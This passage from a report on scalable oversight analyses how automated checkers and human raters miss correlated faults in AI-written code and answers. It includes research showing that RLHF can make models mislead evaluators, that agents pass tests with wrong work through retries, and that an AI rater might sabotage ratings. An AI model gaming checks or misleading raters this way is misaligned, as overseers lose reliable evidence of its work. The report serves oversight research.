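A fall in r doesn't prove that the reviewer has become careless. Suppose the old checker leaves 30 defects, of which the reviewer finds 15. The new checker catches ten more, all among the 15 the reviewer would have found. The same reviewer, working just as hard, now finds five of the remaining 20, so r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the number of escapes stays at 15. The system gets worse only if the reviewer starts to miss defects they would have found before, or if more flagged defects pass without repair. Testing for either change would require varying how much the checker catches, which Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment on silent defects did not do.

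Better detection may also achieve little if the repairs are poor. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) had a weak language model retry the answers a detector flagged on a 1,319-question test. The flags were already right about 88% of the time, but only about 12% of the retries on wrong answers succeeded. Perfect flags would have added at most 58 correct answers, while perfect repairs would have added about 415.

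### Trying again until the checker passes

The value of s rises with the number of times people try to pass the checker. Suppose a cosmetic change, which leaves the cause of the failure in place, has a 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five independent tries passes is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the reviewer handles 15% of flagged defects this way, s is 0.03 with one try per defect and about 0.1 with five. For 80 flagged defects, that means about two extra escapes with one try each and about eight with five.

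However, tries on the same defect are rarely independent. The average chance of 0.2 might mean that any cosmetic change would pass for a fifth of defects and none would for the rest. Five tries would then still pass only 20% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this kind of variation in how often a small language model solved maths problems. The model was right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The estimate based on its success rate for each problem was only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

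More tries also change which work gets accepted. Suppose an agent is right one time in five on some task, and the tests pass all its correct attempts and a tenth of its wrong ones. Then 71% of its passing attempts are correct, whether it passes on the first try or the fiftieth. On a harder task that it gets right one time in twenty, only 34% are correct. Easy tasks mostly pass early, so work that needed many tries comes disproportionately from hard tasks, where passing work is less likely to be correct.

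Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with programming problems, using a small set of tests to accept solutions and a much larger set to check whether they were right. Accepted solutions were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, even unlimited tries would not have matched a single try by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers penalized each wrong solution accepted, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with no penalty for the tries themselves, and for a weak model it could be zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly recommends recording how many times a check ran before it passed, since a pass on the sixth try may deserve a closer look than one on the first.

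When people revise work until it passes, they repair or disguise every defect the checker can detect, so it can't detect any that remain. In the example where 26 defects escape, the checker could originally detect 80 of the 100. People repaired 72 of these and disguised eight, so the reviewer starts with 28 defects, the eight disguised ones and the 20 the checker could never detect. Running the same tests again would find none of them, even though the checker catches 80% of defects in fresh work.

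Later work may build on these faults. In the staged projects of *FeatureArc*, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. Even when an agent's own tests passed, its work failed the hidden tests in 28.7% of stages that followed a successful stage and 75.5% of those that followed a failed one. Some projects were probably harder throughout, which would explain part of this difference.

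### When checkers and reviewers miss the same faults

A reviewer adds most by finding defects that the checker misses. Suppose the checker flags 70 of 100 defects and a reviewer working alone would find 50. If the two are independent, 15 defects escape both. If all 50 are among the 70 that the checker flags, 30 escape. If the 50 include all 30 that the checker misses, none escape. The reviewer would find 50 defects alone in each case, but r, the share of the checker's misses that the reviewer finds, is 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively.

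Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and using the majority output, assuming that different programmers would make different mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

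The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some shared mistakes came from a poor understanding of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share.

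In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

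Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a majority of three failed on 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average. It failed 10,469 times, but the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 contest problems. A majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently.

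AI judges, which mark other models' answers, also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too. But more accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

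Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

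These shared errors make agreement among judges weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. But the leading models were far more accurate, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time, so judges with less correlated errors aren't necessarily better. Some of the errors the leading models shared may be mistakes in the reference answers.

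Adding judges and taking a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found this on a set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges, but not on a set of science questions. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

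These studies compare programs with programs and models with models, so they don't measure how much a human reviewer's mistakes overlap with a checker's. The overlap could be small, since the human raters in Jain and colleagues' study did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI was least confident. But a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before the code may adopt the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

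### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

An agent that mistakenly thinks a billing program should round every line of an invoice will probably write a test that expects the resulting total, so the incorrect code will pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence, and that reviewers must now check both the code and whether the tests capture what they wanted.

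Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 language models to write tests for 318 faulty pieces of real Java code and for their corrected versions. When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests required the faulty behaviour, compared with 0.46% when they saw the corrected code. Only 2.98% of the tests exposed the fault, compared with 8.51%. The models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading ones from faulty code, perhaps because they were better at working out what the code did.

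The models did better when they first described what the code should do and then wrote tests from that description alone, without seeing the code. They exposed the fault in an average of 73 of the 318 cases, up from 45. They still missed most, and the description sometimes repeated the code's mistake. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even with a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that would trigger the faults.

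A project's older tests often don't run the code that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that these tests ran only 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In almost two-thirds of the Python changes, they ran none of the changed lines. The tests that agents add may also be unable to detect whether a repair worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make slow code faster and found that, in 17 of 28 accepted changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the original code. Those tests may have checked that the new code gave the same results, but they provided no evidence that it was faster.

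AI-written tests aren't necessarily worse than human ones. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that AI-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human tests detected 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the AI, because bugs that the human tests had caught early would seldom have been recorded. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), researchers planted small faults in programs. Human tests caught 57% of them, and tests from three agents caught 55% to 75%. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about tests in real projects.

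Experiments with planted faults start from code that is assumed to work, so an agent can learn the right behaviour by reading it. They show that agents can protect working code against later damage, but not that an agent's tests would reveal its own misunderstanding of the task, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues studied.

### Passing changes that maintainers reject

Tests written by people can also miss a lot. METR asked four maintainers of three established Python projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after an adjustment for their strictness. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They knew the changes had passed tests but couldn't run tests themselves. METR also told them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, which made the standard easier for the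 AI to meet.

In the escape formula, these rejections measure only what the tests miss, because the maintainers caught the problems before they reached users. Some rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the share of passing changes with a real fault was lower than the rejection rate. Newer models didn't always produce fewer such faults. Maintainers found more passing changes that didn't work properly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the newer model also passed the tests much more often.

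The models got only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models might do much better. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, but this trend largely disappeared when it considered only models that were the best available when released.

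Many reviewers say they distrust a pass on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For every type of change, respondents who rated AI-written work lower outnumbered those who rated it higher. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, where 146 respondents rated the AI's work lower and 21 rated it higher. The study found no evidence that this distrust depended on reviewing experience. But acting on it takes time, and a reviewer with a long queue may accept changes they would question in a survey.

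## What this means for scalable oversight of AI models

A reviewer who approves a faulty change to a billing program lets one fault through. If an AI developer uses that approval to train a model, the model also becomes more likely to produce the same kind of fault.

### From a model's output to its reward

Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 changes, of which 700 are correct. The automated tests pass all the correct changes and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. Human raters then see the 760 passing changes, each with its test results. If the raters examine the code and approve every correct change but only a fifth of the wrong ones, they approve 712 changes, of which 12 (1.7%) are wrong. If they rely on the test results instead, they approve all 760, of which 60 (7.9%) are wrong.

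In the second case, the human labels add no information to the test results. Let Y stand for whether a change is correct, V for the tests' verdict and H for the human label. If H depends only on V, then

P(Y | V, H) = P(Y | V)

so someone who already knows the verdict learns nothing more about the change from the label. The developer's records still count 760 changes as approved by a person. A developer who assumed that the raters had worked independently would expect 1.7% of those changes to be wrong, when the real figure is nearly five times as high.

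Using a critic model instead of tests adds another problem, because a critic may object to things that aren't wrong. If raters accept every objection, they reject some correct work, and training then discourages the model from doing whatever the critic mistakenly objected to.

Training then uses the raters' labels as a reward. In one simple method, the model learns to imitate only the outputs that raters approved. This can help even if raters approve every change that passes the automated checker. A model that imitated the 760 passing changes perfectly would get 92% of its work right, up from 70%.

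Results can be much worse on hard tasks. Suppose that of every 100 attempts at one, 5 are correct, 15 are wrong but pass the tests, and 80 fail. If raters approve every attempt that passes, the model learns from 20 attempts, 15 of them wrong. After training, nearly all its attempts pass, and three-quarters of those are wrong. More rounds of training don't help, because correct and incorrect work get the same reward. If raters instead rejected four-fifths of the wrong attempts that pass, the ratio of correct to wrong work would grow fivefold each round, and the share of passing work that is correct would rise from 25% to 63% after one round and 89% after two. But if these raters always miss the same kind of fault, the first round removes all the other kinds and the share stays at 63% in later rounds.

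A developer may also use the labels to decide whether to release the model. Suppose raters must approve 95% of a trial batch before release. If they approve everything that passes the tests, their approval rate only measures how often the model passes, and the model that gets three-quarters of the hard tasks wrong would meet the threshold.

### Critics, debate and training that persuades

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can make wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly. After this training, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some faulty programs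 passed every test the evaluators had written. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, and with more time they might have caught more errors. But nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, so ordinary training for human approval was enough to produce the effect.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to help human raters by pointing out faults in code. It caught more faults than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many faults as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. The people seem to have contributed mainly by removing false positives, which is useful but doesn't protect against faults that a critic misses.

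Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could quote from them. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Jain and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who studied fact-checking, conclude from earlier work that debate helps only when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. People supervising a capable AI system are often in that position, but a rater who could check the evidence directly may gain little from debate.

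### Showing raters a verdict or only the evidence

DeepMind's study also tested what to show the people who take over the AI's least certain cases. The AI rater searched the web for each sentence, chose quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Jain and colleagues showed different parts of this output to separate groups of online workers, about 72 in each, and gave one group no help. They compared the groups on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, which it judged correctly 60.5% of the time.

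Raters without help got 71.3% right where the AI's verdict was correct and 61.5% where it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and chosen quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%. The 2.5-point gain where the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance, but the evidence did no visible harm even though the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best where the AI was right, at about 86%. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, although they saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be mistaken.

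Showing raters a verdict with reasons or a confidence score did harm, while a verdict alone did no statistically clear harm. Asking an AI checker for an explanation can therefore make raters more likely to accept its mistakes. Overall, only the raters who saw just the evidence clearly did better than those without help, by 73.3% to 69.3%.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of deference. When the AI is right 60.5% of the time, a 15-point gain in rater accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels out a loss of about 23 points on the cases it gets wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same gain and loss would raise average accuracy by about 13 points. The raters would look much better with the AI's help, even though they were catching fewer of its mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason for having raters.

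The study also tested a simple form of debate, in which raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate neither helped nor harmed the raters. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored the arguments, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

As the pool of raters gained practice, their individual accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the last. By then, showing them the evidence, which had been the best form of help, no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate. This could have happened without raters becoming more deferential, because people who are right more often on their own lose more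 when they follow the same bad advice.

Practice may also explain part of the gain in the study's best result. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the raters' majority vote gave 91.3% accuracy when the raters saw the evidence, compared with 89.3% when they had no help. But some of the raters who saw the evidence had already taken part in earlier rounds, and in the last round the same combination reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. These overseers still got better at checking over time, which is good news for the report's main question. The researchers compared groups drawn from the same pool, though, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

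### Did the screen for Humanity's Last Exam reward wrong answers?

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to compare AI models. Each proposed question first went through an automated screen, which rejected it if leading AI models gave the official answer. Human experts reviewed the rest, but they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. The writers of the best questions won prizes of $500 or $5,000.

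In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

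One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published lists don't count it as terrestrial matter. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the screen.

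Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, replied with their own checks. They reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They also argued that experts disagree about as often over other difficult benchmarks. Experts can disagree with a correct answer, so the true error rate may be well below 29%. But the reply doesn't show whether the screen made errors more common, because that depends on how many of the proposed questions had wrong answers before screening.

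A calculation shows how the screen could have had this effect. Suppose writers propose 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. The models fail 15% of the 950 sound questions, or about 143, and 49 of the 50 others, because a correct answer to those doesn't match the official one. The roughly 192 questions the models fail pass the screen, and 26% of them have wrong official answers, up from 5% before the screen. The pass rate is about 19%, close to the real one of about 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts. If the models had failed 80% of the sound questions, only 6% of those that passed would have had wrong official answers. As models improve, wrong official answers therefore make up a larger share of the questions that pass a screen like this.

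Writers could also revise a rejected question and try again, making it either harder or so obscure or ambiguous that no model would guess the intended answer. Either change could win a prize if the human reviewers didn't notice the difference, and the five-minute limit meant they could skip some of the checks most likely to reveal it.

Later corrections to the exam fit this explanation. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. More than 668 may have had correct answers, because some revisions changed only the explanation, and many of the undecided questions were in subjects where the reviewers couldn't establish the answer.

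OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer the reviewers had corrected, and from 33% to 43% on all the text-only questions. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on corrected questions suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a corrected wording or answer, and most of the other models give a similar figure. Before correction, every model scored much lower on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. Afterwards, every model scored higher on them, as one would expect if many had passed the screen because their official answers were wrong and not because they were unusually hard.

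This evidence has two weaknesses. Zhai and colleagues tested newer models than the original screen used, and the older models might have failed some of these questions even if the official answers had been right. The reviewers also used AI-generated solutions as supporting evidence, and these could have biased the corrected answers towards those that models tend to give. Still, the screen almost certainly favoured wrong answers to some degree, because it rejected questions only when a model's answer matched the official one. To find out how many of the exam's errors the screen caused, experts would have to check a sample of proposed questions before the models saw them, then see which ones passed.

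Searching for questions that models fail is much safer when people can easily check the answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also looked for surprising failures, but chose simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Anyone who looks at the picture can spot a wrong official answer.

### What pass rates and agreement hide

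Developers often check raters by measuring how often they agree with each other or with an automated verdict. Suppose a checker is right on 90% of outputs. A rater who copies it is also right on 90% and agrees with it every time. A rater who works alone and is equally accurate, but makes independent mistakes, agrees with it only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A developer who kept the raters with the highest agreement would therefore choose the rater who copies the checker, and so adds no information, over the one who works alone.

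Even overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the independent rater from the copier. The difference shows only in cases the checker gets wrong, where the independent rater is right 90% of the time and the copier is never right. A pass rate is even less informative, because it rises both when the model improves and when the model finds more ways to pass without being correct.

To measure whether raters are judging the output or copying the checker, a developer needs cases where someone has established the right answer without relying on the checker. Jain and colleagues could detect deference because they had reliable labels and separated the cases by whether the AI was right. A developer could also show each output to two randomly chosen groups of raters, telling one group that the checker passed it and the other that the checker failed it. If the labels follow the verdict regardless of the output,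 the raters are copying the checker.

These tests need a lot of data when the checker is good. If 8% of passing work is wrong, a sample of 100 passes contains only about eight mistakes, and a developer would need about 1,250 passes to find 100 mistakes. Planting faults takes less work, but people may notice planted faults more easily than those that survive training. Jain and colleagues point out that reliable labels will also become harder to get as AI systems overtake the experts who supply them.

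A model's confident disagreement with an official answer is a good reason to check that answer. Zhai and colleagues found that errors in the exam were strongly associated with the models' confidence. When reviewers corrected the questions and answers, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its measured accuracy shrank by more than half. But a developer who replaced the official answer with the model's without checking it would again have only one source of evidence.

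### Fewer human decisions, or no independent check?

Some researchers want people to make fewer but more important decisions, because machines can now handle most routine ones. In the fact-checking study, the AI correctly judged roughly 92% of the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident, according to a recalculation from the published figures. Unaided raters correctly judged 75% of all the sentences, or 83% after practice. Giving a person the final verdict on every sentence would therefore have made the results worse. Anthropic's tester study, in which few people refused a dangerous command, also suggests that asking for more approvals doesn't produce more scrutiny.

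Directing reviewers to the cases an agent is most likely to get wrong can save a lot of work. Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records, using each agent's stated confidence to help decide which audits a clinician should review. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first agent's audits but only 29.6% of the second's. An agent whose confidence better predicts its mistakes needs less supervision, even if it makes just as many. But a target of 76% still allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong, and a hospital that wanted far fewer mistakes would presumably need more review.

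The first argument against removing people is that an AI makes some of its mistakes confidently. In the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were in the 280 sentences passed to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences that no person would have seen. Better raters could not have caught these, because the AI's confidence determined which sentences the raters received. If training rewarded the model for looking confident, even fewer of its mistakes might reach a person.

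Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved. People's values change, so an AI system can't settle what they want in a new situation without asking them. A sufficiently capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. A second AI rater would protect against this only if it didn't share the first one's faults or aims, which is hard to assume given the evidence that models make similar mistakes.

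A person who copies the automated checker does not provide an independent check. Keeping such people in the process may even do harm, because their approval makes the developer more confident without making the work more reliable. The same problem can arise when a manager approves a model's release from a summary of 100,000 AI ratings, since the manager may be repeating all of the AI's verdicts at once.

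Wang and colleagues propose a different division of work between coding agents and users. The agent would stop when it has to choose between ways of doing the task and let the user decide, instead of asking the user to judge a finished change. The user can make these choices without reading every line of code. This doesn't replace checking the result, since the agent may carry out a good plan badly.

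The evidence supports removing people from many routine verdicts, provided they still examine some of the work the AI is confident about. A random sample of that work would let them estimate how many mistakes go undetected, which they can't learn from the cases the AI sends them. The evidence gives little support for requiring a person to approve everything, since people who approve everything add almost no information.

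### How well the evidence from other fields carries over

Most of the checkers in hospitals and software companies reviewed work that nobody had designed to pass them. A doctor doesn't choose a drug because the alert software will miss the danger, and a programmer who forgets to release a lock isn't trying to hide the mistake from the analyser, so such a checker can keep catching about the same share of mistakes for years. Training a model on a checker's verdicts, like revising work until it passes, leaves mainly the mistakes the checker misses, so a detection rate measured beforehand may be much too high afterwards.

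People in these fields did sometimes work to pass the check. Nurses scanned copied wristbands, students resubmitted programs until their scores rose, and developers silenced warnings. Those examples are closer to AI training, but each person made relatively few attempts and usually knew what they were doing. Training can reward a model over a vast number of attempts, so the model may find weaknesses that the checker's designers had not thought of. Question writers for Humanity's Last Exam fall between these people and a model in training, because they had a strong incentive to defeat an automated screen and many chances to try.

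Raters may also make a different kind of mistake than doctors do. Most of the alerts that doctors dismissed in the Korean emergency department were invalid, whereas DeepMind's AI rater was usually right, which gives people a reason to agree with it. High override rates in hospitals are therefore weak evidence of how often raters will accept a wrong verdict from an AI. The nurses who stopped reading labels because they trusted the scanner are a better comparison.

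The classroom evidence applies mainly to how raters learn. Students who could get complete answers from an AI learned less, while DeepMind's raters became more accurate with practice. These results are compatible because many of the raters had practised without help and the others still had to give their own verdicts. A rater who always started from a convincing AI explanation might not have improved in the same way.

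AI developers can retrain a critic whenever they discover a kind of fault it misses, whereas hospitals may leave a faulty alert rule unchanged for years. But raters who only repeat the critic's verdict won't discover the faults it misses.

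## Measures that keep reviewers looking into failures

A measure helps only if it changes whatever leads reviewers to settle for a passing check. Removing false warnings should help someone who is sensibly ignoring a poor checker, but it doesn't help someone who can't diagnose the failure. Hospitals have mostly tried to improve the warnings, while airports add artificial threats to the bags that screeners inspect. Researchers have also tried changing when people see the machine's answer and what they have to justify. The newest proposals are to test whether people understand the work they approved.

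### Fewer and better alerts

If clinicians override alerts because most are false, removing the false ones should make them respond more often to similar alerts that remain. If they override alerts because they get too many, the same change should make them respond more often to every kind of alert.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) tested both predictions at a Baltimore hospital. In January 2014, the hospital switched off its alerts about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept those about severe ones. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after. The researchers looked separately at orders with only one alert, to be sure which alert the clinician was responding to. Clinicians accepted an alert by erasing the order.

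| Kind of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |

The hospital had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to the other kinds of alert, but they did not. Even the rise for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the records from before the change didn't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. Suppose there were as many severe alerts before as after, and clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of those and 1.5% of the intermediate ones. The overall rate would then have been 2.1%, and switching off the intermediate alerts would have raised it to 3.9% without anyone paying more attention. Some hospitals that redesigned their alerts one at a time report much larger rises in how often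 staff act on them, but those figures need the same caution, because removing the alerts that people ignore raises the average.

The alerts that remained in Baltimore were also hard to use. They showed the categories of the two drugs, but clinicians had to click to see which drugs were involved and how serious the interaction was. Ray and colleagues point out that if clinicians underestimate a danger, stating it more clearly may help more than reducing the number of alerts, because having fewer alerts could leave some dangerous orders without one.

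An alert that doctors dislike can still have some effect. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors at a Japanese university hospital, who ranked a warning about prescriptions with seven or more drugs as the second most annoying. The warning concerned a cut in the hospital's payments, which was meant to discourage such prescriptions as part of a government effort. The hospital removed this warning and a notice about powerful drugs, which spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not increase, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. The hospital saw no resulting harm to patients. The study didn't measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

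Finding the worst alerts doesn't have to take long. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned bedside nurses when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. Its designers had meant it for infection-control staff, and many nurses thought it wasn't their job. But about half of the interruptions concerned regulation or compliance, so a hospital may not be free to remove them even if everyone ignores them.

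The Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a longer programme at Valley Children's Healthcare, where a small team met weekly to review alerts. For example, the team moved a reminder to turn patients every two hours into the nurses' task list and rewrote a lead screening alert that had overlooked some test results. Over two years, the time staff spent on alerts fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. Staff say people now pay attention to alerts, but the article gives no response rates. The time saved is a benefit even if nobody responds differently, and unlike a hard stop, removing a useless alert doesn't delay anyone's treatment. Google's limit on false warnings also saves developers time.

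### Planting known faults

Better alerts don't help with faults that the checker misses, and a reviewer who rarely finds such a fault may stop expecting one. Airport screeners have the same problem, since almost no bag contains a bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. When the screener reports the threat, a message reveals that it was artificial.

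People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This effect remained when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success with planted targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and only one display in ten contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and pointing it out after each answer, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms.

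The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students first looked at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not look at more shapes in total. This may explain why the benefit did not extend to the other letter.

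The fourth experiment tested whether students needed the feedback. They found the more frequently planted letter 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5% without planting, and the improvement did not differ significantly between students who got feedback and those who didn't. Seeing targets more often therefore seems to matter more than getting feedback. Students who got feedback were more accurate overall, which Becker and colleagues attribute partly to motivation. But their advantage was not clearly larger in the part with planted targets, so they may simply have been better at the task.

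Real screeners may generalise better than these students did. The researchers chose T and O because they share almost no features, whereas in an earlier experiment with guns and knives, planted weapons helped people find different weapons later. Becker and colleagues also cite evidence that screeners detected more threats at airports that used the system than at airports that didn't. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the planted images, and much of the performance data is secret.

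Screeners can also learn to recognise planted images for the wrong reasons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 planted images and judged 34% unrealistic. For example, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay in plain view on top of a purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had added one to a bag.

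Screeners at this airport found 88% of planted threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. They could reach that average by finding 97% of the unrealistic images and only 83% of the others. The score is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test. Under EU rules, screeners whose score is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. This encourages them to look carefully, but also to learn what planted images look like.

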